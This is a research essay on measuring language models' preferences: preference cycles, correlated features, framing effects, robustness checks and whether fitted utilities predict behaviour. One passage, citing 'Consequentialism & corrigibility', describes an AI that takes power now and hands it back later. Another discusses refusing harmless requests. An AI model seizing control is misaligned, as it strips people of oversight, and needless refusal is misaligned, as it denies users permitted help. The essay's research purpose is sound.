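|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three pairs of weights fit the training data equally well, because the data only compare careful answers that have a warning with careless answers that don't. They score the other two kinds of answer differently. With weights of 2 and 0, adding a warning doesn't change an answer's score, all else equal. With weights of 0 and 2, a careless answer with a warning scores higher than a careful one without.

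Many training methods penalise large weights, often by the sum of their squares. That sum is 4 for the first and last rows but 2 for the middle one, so such a method divides the credit equally between care and the warning. The model then prefers a warning to none, all else equal, although the people who supplied the comparisons never expressed a view on warnings alone. The model's answers contain no cycle, so the consistency check can't detect the mistake.

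Features in real training data rarely go together so perfectly, and a few careful answers without warnings would be enough to tell the three rows apart. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often reward models or language models merge features in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Gui and Toubia, who studied predictions about shoppers, not a model's own values. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their survey of people, in which prices were random, and tested it on product groups left out of the training data. Its predicted purchase probabilities were off by 0.134 on average. When they added Amazon purchase records to the training data, which list what people bought but not what they looked at but didn't buy, the error rose to 0.233.

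When the prompts in training and testing explained how the researchers had set the survey's prices, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.120. This suggests that a model can keep associations from different sources apart if the prompts explain where the data came from. But the Amazon records, unlike the survey, contain only purchases. The model could simply have learned from them that people usually buy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of correlated features.

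It can be hard to tell whether a model has merged two features or inferred one from the other. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from their fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They interpret this as a bias in the model's values. GPT-4o might value nationality itself, but it might also assume that the Japanese person is in better health, or have learned to rate descriptions that mention Japan more favourably. Researchers could check for such assumptions by repeating the questions with the same age, health and cause of death for everyone. If the difference disappeared, assumptions about those details would explain it. If it remained, researchers would still have to separate nationality from whatever else the model associates with each country.

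### Wording and menus

A model's stated preferences can change with how the options are presented, even when the outcomes stay fixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a test from July 2026 in which twelve models chose between investments described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The ranking of investments was almost perfectly transitive, and models nearly always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. But moving an investment to another position in the list could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other.

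The second effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. Suppose a model chooses x 75% of the time and y 25%, odds of 3 to 1. If a bad third option attracts 4% of the choices, x should get 72% and y 24%. If x gets 60% and y 36% instead, the odds have fallen to about 1.7 to 1. The model still ranks x above y, but if the original odds had been 1.1 to 1, the same proportional fall would have made y the favourite.

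*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that the instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent between options. A check that uses only order should therefore be more reliable than fitted utilities, because the gaps between those utilities depend on how often a model chooses each option. The investments the models chose between had only two features, both stated as numbers, so the models had much less to infer than they would from a description of an AI's behaviour.

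A smaller, older test found outright reversals. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the preference-testing software PrefGraph, gave GPT-4o-mini workplace tasks such as routing support tickets and screening job applicants. Each task had five possible actions, and the model chose from every pair and from five sets of three. In one case, it preferred a phone interview with an applicant to putting the application on hold, but it chose the hold when automatic rejection was also an option. PrefGraph attributes such reversals to the compromise effect, behavioural economists' term for people's tendency to choose a middle option.

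GPT-4o-mini produced 37 reversals across 1,250 menus of three options, and 15 of the reversals were in job screening. Depending on the task, between 74% and 92% of the combinations of case and instructions passed SARP, the test that forbids every cycle between different options. A combination can fail because the model's answers about pairs are intransitive or because of a reversal. A choice from three options adds an arrow from the chosen action to each of the others, so a reversal creates a two-step cycle even if the answers about pairs are perfectly transitive. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency, since these answers came from a temperature of 0, and at 0.7 only 8% to 12% of menus got mixed answers over 20 repetitions. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and also wrote the cases, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

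Order matters in longer lists of answers too. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou asked models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and found that merely reordering the answers made the models' outputs inconsistent.

### A preference that reverses with context

Suppose a respondent compares three ways in which an assistant could handle a request, and answers three questions about them:

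- refusing is better than complying in full;
- complying in full is better than complying with a warning;
- complying with a warning is better than refusing.

These answers form a strict cycle. None of the questions says what the request was, though, and the options may suggest different ones. A choice between refusing and complying in full might bring to mind somebody asking how to make a weapon. A choice between a warning and a refusal might suggest a question about cleaning products, where refusing would be absurd. If so, "refusing" stands for two different outcomes, and the researcher can give each its own node. The answers then form a chain:

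1. refusing a harmful request;
2. complying in full;
3. complying with a warning;
4. refusing a harmless request.

The cycle is gone, but the chain also ranks refusing a harmful request above refusing a harmless one, which nobody asked about. The two middle nodes also still cover both kinds of request. A fuller repair splits all three behaviours by kind of request. The ranking then depends on which kind the respondent had in mind when comparing full compliance with a warning.

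| Request assumed in the second question | Ranking for harmful requests | Ranking for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusing over full compliance over a warning | a warning over refusing |
| harmless | refusing over full compliance | full compliance over a warning over refusing |

Both versions pass the cycle check. The second is more plausible, because a warning is clutter on a harmless answer, and it would be strange to prefer full compliance to a warning when the request is harmful. In either case, the respondent does not hold the preference "refuse rather than comply, all else equal", because the value of refusing depends on the harm, just as the preferred value of a feature in a CP-net can depend on the value of its parent.

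The same cycle could also arise if the model holds several rankings at once and draws a different one each time it answers. Describing the unstated request in the question would help distinguish the two explanations. The answers to each comparison should settle on one option if the missing request caused the cycle, but stay mixed if the model is switching between rankings.

PrefGraph gives one hint that models treat some contexts as different in kind. In severe content moderation cases, GPT-4o-mini occasionally refused to pick any of the mild actions available. The SARP test counted these refusals as violations, but PrefGraph suggests reading them instead as a fixed limit on what the model would do. If so, a rule such as "the mildest action that works, all else equal" would hold only up to some level of severity.

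### How finely to describe outcomes

Splitting nodes can make the consistency check meaningless. A researcher could treat every option in every question as a separate outcome, on the grounds that each question suggests slightly different circumstances. Twenty two-option questions would then give forty nodes and twenty arrows. No two arrows would share a node, so the graph could never contain a cycle, whatever the respondent said.

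*Consequentialism & corrigibility* reports a 2018 argument by Rohin Shah that if an agent may have preferences over entire histories of the universe, any behaviour could be optimal for it. The post's example is a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, repeatedly returning to the one he started with. If he cares about which pizza he eats, he is wasting his money, but if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting what he pays for. An observer can't tell which is true from the swaps alone.

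Refusing to split a node can be just as misleading. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argues that some sensible preferences can't be expressed as a ranking of end states. An AI that wants people to remain in control cares about the whole course of events. If it only wanted people to end up in control, it could take power now and hand it back much later. A graph whose nodes describe only end states would use the same node for this temporary takeover and for people staying in control throughout.

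The cycle check therefore needs limits on splitting that come from outside the graph. One is to require a split to make new predictions. In the refusal example, the researcher can describe a harmful and a harmless request and ask about all three pairs of behaviours for each. The proposed explanation requires four things:

- refusing beats full compliance for the harmful request;
- a warning beats refusing for the harmless request;
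- full compliance beats a warning for at least one of them;
- neither set of three answers forms a cycle.

Six questions with two possible answers each can be answered in 64 ways, and only five meet all four conditions, so random answers would pass about 8% of the time. If a respondent passes for many different requests, that is good evidence that harm was the missing feature. A graph with a separate node for every question would have been consistent with any answers.

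Each split also makes it harder to predict one answer from another. If every request has its own node for refusing, an answer about refusing one request no longer helps to predict answers about others, as it would if refusing were a single outcome. A researcher can compare a coarse and a fine description by how well each predicts answers left out of the fitting, and keep a distinction only if it improves the predictions. This test favours splits by harm over splits by, say, the day of the week, unless the day affects the answers.

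The level of detail that best explains people's answers may be too fine for a developer building a system from them, because the system may not be able to detect the differences those answers depend on. A rule that depends on whether a user is lying is of little use to an assistant that can't tell. If the assistant can only judge how dangerous a request looks, its developer needs people's preferences about requests that look dangerous.

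### What the robustness checks cover

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes would alter their results. They fitted GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities again under five kinds of variation:

- translations into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian;
- altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors;
- different phrasings of the question, such as "Which of these choices would you select?";
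- different labels for the options, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2";
- a long programming task placed before the question.

The fitted utilities correlated strongly across the variations, far more than randomly generated ones did. In a separate test, the utilities of seven outcomes hardly changed as more and more of the programming task was revealed. These results are good evidence that the utilities are not an accident of one prompt, at least for these two models. They also fit the finding that the order of preferences over investments is more stable than their strength.

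Many answers can change even when the correlation is strong. If two sets of utilities are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, they rank about 10% of pairs in opposite orders, or about 12,600 pairs among 500 outcomes. Most of these pairs would be close in utility, like the pairs that cause most contradictions, so the correlations don't show how many cycles come from wording.

More importantly, the checks change the wording of a question but keep the meaning of each description, including everything it suggests. A model that assumes a Japanese person is healthier will probably assume so in French, with typing errors, and with the options labelled "Red" and "Blue". Its utilities would then be the same each time, but they would reflect more than nationality. The checks also don't add a third option, let the model say that it has no preference, separate features that usually go together,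 or supply the missing circumstances, so they hardly test the effects of background, correlated features or context.

### Better questions

Researchers can remedy missing background by supplying it. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some respondents information about a background feature and withholding it from others. Fixing the background lets a researcher estimate the controlled direct effect, the part of the studied feature's effect that doesn't run through the background. For example, if people are less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy when the survey doesn't mention alliances, but equally willing to attack either when it says that neither country is an ally, then beliefs about alliances explain the difference.

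Specifying some details of a scenario still leaves respondents free to make different assumptions about the rest. When Dafoe and colleagues told respondents about the country's alliances, trade and military strength, the two groups' beliefs about those features and closely related ones became more similar, but their beliefs about its region, wealth, religion, racial make-up and oil reserves still differed greatly. Researchers can't specify everything either, because a long list of details soon describes something respondents find implausible.

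Details can also distort a model's choice by drawing its attention. Once Gui and Toubia had specified a competing product's price, the simulated shoppers, unlike real shoppers, always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. In another test, they gradually increased the number of characteristics describing each simulated person from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse. Including a few details that plausibly affect the answer is better than including a full biography.

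Researchers can also explain why the feature has the value it does. In their survey about the nuclear country, Dafoe and colleagues described a fragile democracy whose president was shot. In one version he survived and so did democracy; in the other he died and the army took over. Because the outcome depended on where the bullet struck, respondents could infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion, and this design produced by far the smallest differences in background beliefs. A question about warnings could similarly describe a software fault that deleted the warning from a randomly chosen half of an assistant's replies. Respondents could then infer nothing about the request from a missing warning.

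Such stories need careful wording. In a survey about subsidised childcare, respondents read that their employer allocated places by lottery and that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still held somewhat different beliefs about the firm. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that, because the survey didn't give the odds, winners may have assumed there were many places and losers that there were few.

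Gui and Toubia told the models that the price was random and gave its range. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the comparison did not hold all else equal, because the original prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the new one told it that it was an expert at predicting customers. The change of role may account for some of the improvement. Gui and Toubia could measure the error against real people's purchases. A model's own preferences have no such benchmark, so a researcher can see that an explanation changes the answers but not whether it makes them more accurate.

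When a preference depends on context, the researcher should ask a separate question for each context, such as "If the request is harmful, is refusing better than complying with a warning?" The number of questions grows quickly, since three two-valued features turn one question into eight. The researcher can reasonably start with the features that appear in the respondent's reasons, or with the statements that form a preference cycle.

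Letting a model express no preference removes arrows that exist only because the format forced a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when a model may choose indifference. Kabir and colleagues also got different results when they didn't force models to choose from a list, and the models' answers then matched the culture in question more closely. A single neutral option would still mix up ties, gaps in the model's preferences and questions that leave out something important. Offering a separate answer for each would help, and a model that answers "it depends" could be asked what it depends on.

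For features that occur together, the best method is to edit real replies in pairs. The researcher takes a careful reply and a careless one, makes a version of each with and without a warning, and asks the model about all four. Two of these combinations were missing from the training data in the earlier example, and those two distinguish the three sets of weights. Adding a warning also makes a reply longer, so the researcher should make another version with a neutral sentence of the same length instead. If both additions increase the model's preference for a reply equally, the model is responding to length.

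An edit may still change what the model assumes about the situation. Dafoe and colleagues recommend checking this with placebo tests, which are questions about background features that the edit should not affect. For the edited replies, a researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation how dangerous the user's request seems. If the model rates the same request as more dangerous when the reply contains a warning, its preference between the two replies partly reflects that judgement, and the next round of questions should state how dangerous the request is.

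## Whether consistent answers predict behaviour

Even if a model's answers to well-worded questions all fit one ranking, that ranking may not influence what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues claim that it does influence behaviour, and that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. The opposing view is that the ranking describes only how a model answers comparison questions. A model could learn from its training text that people rate a saved life above a kayak, repeat that rating when asked, and never act on it. Both views predict the same answers, so asking more comparison questions can't show which is right.

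### Questions without listed options

Mazeika and colleagues tested their claim by asking models questions to answer in their own words, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. The researchers then checked whether the model had named the option with the highest utility. Larger models did so more often, and the largest did so in over 60% of questions.

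This suggests that the rankings are not just a product of the forced-choice format. If a question has ten possible answers, guessing would match the top one only 10% of the time. The misses aren't strong evidence against the claim, because naming the second-best option counts as a miss. In a random utility model, even a respondent who always follows its utilities will often name an option whose utility is close to that of the top one.

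But the model's answer about the painting is still a stated preference, because the fire is hypothetical and the model gives up nothing to save its favourite. A single association could also explain both sets of answers. A model that associates a painting with fame might choose it in pairwise comparisons and name it in an open question, even if the ranking has no effect outside such questions.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

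Zhou and Ackerman tested whether offering models their preferred outcomes as rewards affected their work. They used rankings they had fitted for seven models. These rankings had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and passed transitivity checks. They covered four domains: followers of different religions, animal species, people of different countries, and political policies.

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which entry was better, without knowing the outcomes. The judges saw each pair in both orders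 and could declare a tie.

The researchers collected 8,400 pairs of entries for this comparison. They also varied the prompt in other ways to see whether anything would change the quality of the work. The table leaves out ties.

| Entry whose wins count | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| high-ranked outcome | low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| high-ranked outcome | healthcare at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
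| appeal to make a strong effort | same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "world-class" writer or translator | "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome. The panel declared a tie in more than half of these pairs. The appeal for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28.

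### Absent preferences or a poor test

The effort comparison rules out the simplest explanations for the lack of an effect, because it shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The appeal for effort produced better work than the children's hospital prompt, so the models weren't already at their limit with the hospital prompt, yet the high-ranked outcomes didn't improve on it.

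Zhou and Ackerman also considered whether the rewards were too small. They divided the pairs into ten groups by the gap in utility between the two outcomes. The high-ranked side won 49.6% of the time in the group with the smallest gaps and 57.3% in the group with the largest, but the rate did not rise steadily in between, and the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Larger gaps than those in the study could still have an effect.

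The experiment does not exclude other explanations. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives, so a model that tries equally hard for any good cause would show no difference. The policy domain partly addresses this, because the models ranked some policies very low, including a total ban on abortion, and the size of the gap had no significant effect there either. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

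The harmful outcomes show that models don't simply ignore the reward. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, not because of their place in the models' rankings. Adding them to the rankings would help. If they came far below everything else, utility might affect the quality of work only at that extreme.

A preference can guide choices without affecting effort. A translator may do equally good work for two charities but give her own money to only one. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that values nationalities unequally might therefore write equally good essays for all of them and still give biased advice about aid. The incentive experiment is good evidence that fitted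 utilities don't motivate better writing, but weak evidence that they don't influence advice or other choices.

### Principles and concrete cases

Researchers can also ask a model for a general principle and then test whether it follows that principle in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and paired each with several scenarios. They worded each question in ten ways, recorded how often a model endorsed a principle, and compared this with how often its choices in the scenarios fitted the principle. If a model endorses a principle in 90% of the wordings but follows it in 50% of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4.

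The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's deviation was 1, meaning it always endorsed one principle and always followed the opposite one. Gu and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also depends on how firm the original endorsement was. A fall from 90% to 50% scores 0.51, while a rise from 50% to 90% scores 0.37.

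A model's choice in a specific scenario can differ from its general answer without contradicting it. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one scenario, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by swerving into one person, and in another it has to hit two. A model could answer yes to the general question, swerve in the first scenario and refuse to in the second, and still be consistent, because the general question was only about sacrificing one life.

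Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model chooses a partner while playing a man called Peter. Its first answer is a belief about people in general, so it needn't match Peter's choice. In a third example, a model that says language models should avoid gender stereotypes must then refer to a nurse as "she" or "he", with no neutral option. Always choosing "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers would be evidence of a stereotype, but a single "she" is not.

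Gu and colleagues attribute the deviations to small changes in context that lead the model to apply a different principle. Some deviations may therefore be failures of the "all else equal" assumption, because the general question left out something that mattered in the scenario. The researchers also found that a model often keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones in the same chat, so they recommend a fresh conversation for each prompt. Answers from one long conversation could make a model look more consistent than it is across separate users.

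The answer format also affects how well stated values predict choices. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model twice, once from abstract comparisons and once from the model's choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When models had to choose an option every time, the correlation varied widely between models.

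Agreement rose markedly when models could give neutral answers to the abstract comparisons and the researchers ranked values by the remaining answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, which means, roughly, that the two rankings ordered about 75% of pairs of values the same way, up from 57%. Firm stated preferences therefore seem to predict choices better than forced ones do.

When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them. Their answers were often neutral, which left few decisive choices to rank the values from, so the drop doesn't mean that they acted against their stated values.

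Mahajan and colleagues also tried adding each model's own stated ranking to its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This often reduced agreement, and consistently did so for Claude models. If the ranking already guided a model's choices, a reminder should have made little difference, although the list of 16 values may have been distracting. They cite earlier work in which such instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

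### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

A model can value something and still choose badly, for example because it fails to plan ahead. Researchers who treat each choice as a direct expression of preference will mistake such errors for values. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once from choices in two-player games. Up to a constant scale, an agent's utility in their model is

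U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE.

Here X is the agent's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ cover money, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The altruism parameter θₐ is the partner's share of the weight on money. A second set of parameters describes how the agent turns these values into choices:

- how reliably it picks actions with higher values;
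- how much it discounts later rounds;
- how often it looks only one round ahead;
- how strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its previous action;
- how often it picks at random.

Suppose each token contributed to a shared project returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.8. If the agent cares only about money, contributing raises its utility when 0.8θₐ is greater than 0.6(1 − θₐ), that is, when θₐ is above 3/7 (about 0.43).

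An agent that contributes every amount from 0 to 10 equally often may be indifferent because its altruism is exactly 3/7, or it may be choosing at random. A researcher can tell which by raising the partner's return to 1.2, since an indifferent agent will contribute more while a random one won't change. Abels and colleagues used the same principle on a larger scale. They created 500 scenarios for each of three games, with different payoffs and partner behaviour, and repeated 100 scenarios ten times to measure how much the choices varied.

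Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played the games and also completed 15 economic choice tasks, such as dividing money with somebody else. In the tasks, all three models gave their partner's money roughly as much weight as their own, with θₐ near 0.5, but in the games θₐ was close to 0. In the example above, that drop changes the contribution from everything to nothing. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games. They took more money for themselves than the task estimates predicted, even in the last round, so poor long-term planning can't explain the whole gap.

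Abels and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour in one game predicts its behaviour in another, using models instructed to adopt particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. In most comparisons, parameters fitted to choices in one game predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. Within each game, the researchers also made better predictions when they estimated preferences and errors together than when they fixed the preferences at the intended values or assumed nearly perfect decisions.

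This is evidence against the view that models have no preferences beyond their answers to comparison questions. Something in their behaviour carries over between games, though the economic tasks don't measure it well. But when models were instructed to care only about the environment, their average environmental weight was 0.985 in a game about averting a shared loss and only 0.423 in one about using up a shared resource. Each game had one wording, and the partners followed scripts that the models knew in advance. A model may also treat a game as a test in which it should earn as much as possible, which would make it look selfish. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not uniquely separate preferences from errors, since a low contribution could reflect either little concern for the partner or poor planning.

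### People who instruct AI agents

People also find it hard to say what they want in a way that predicts their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 US adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, knowing that their answers could affect a bonus payment. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. For each participant, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. The researchers compared each copy's picks in 13 new pairs with the participant's own choices.

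The agent with the earlier choices matched the participant 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with instructions. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and Claude matched 65% of the choices with no information about the participant. Two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to detect departures from expected utility. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%.

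Ellis and Huang describe this as revealed preferences outperforming stated ones. But the participants' choices were like answers to forced-choice questions, except that money was at stake. So the result suggests that a few specific comparisons can convey a person's preferences better than general rules. Much of the gap came from how participants wrote their rules. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent using them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for the participants' own.

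Results varied widely between people. Earlier choices worked better for 46% of participants, written instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for 27%. The advantage of choices was largest for participants who often showed patterns related to the Allais paradox, a well-known departure from expected utility. For example, someone might prefer $10 for certain to an 80% chance of $14, but prefer a 20% chance of $14 to a 25% chance of $10. The probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under expected utility theory the person should have the same preference in both.

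These two answers would pass the cycle check, because they involve four different lotteries and an ordinal utility can represent them. But people who showed more of these patterns were harder to predict. According to the fitted trend, accuracy was about 77% from instructions and 78% from choices for participants with none of the four possible patterns, and about 61% and 68% for those with all four. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions, which makes them harder to put into words.

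Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom the agents differed in accuracy, only 56% picked the more accurate one to choose for them, which is not reliably above chance. When an agent was given both a participant's choices and their instructions, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time, so the same person could get different decisions depending on the model.
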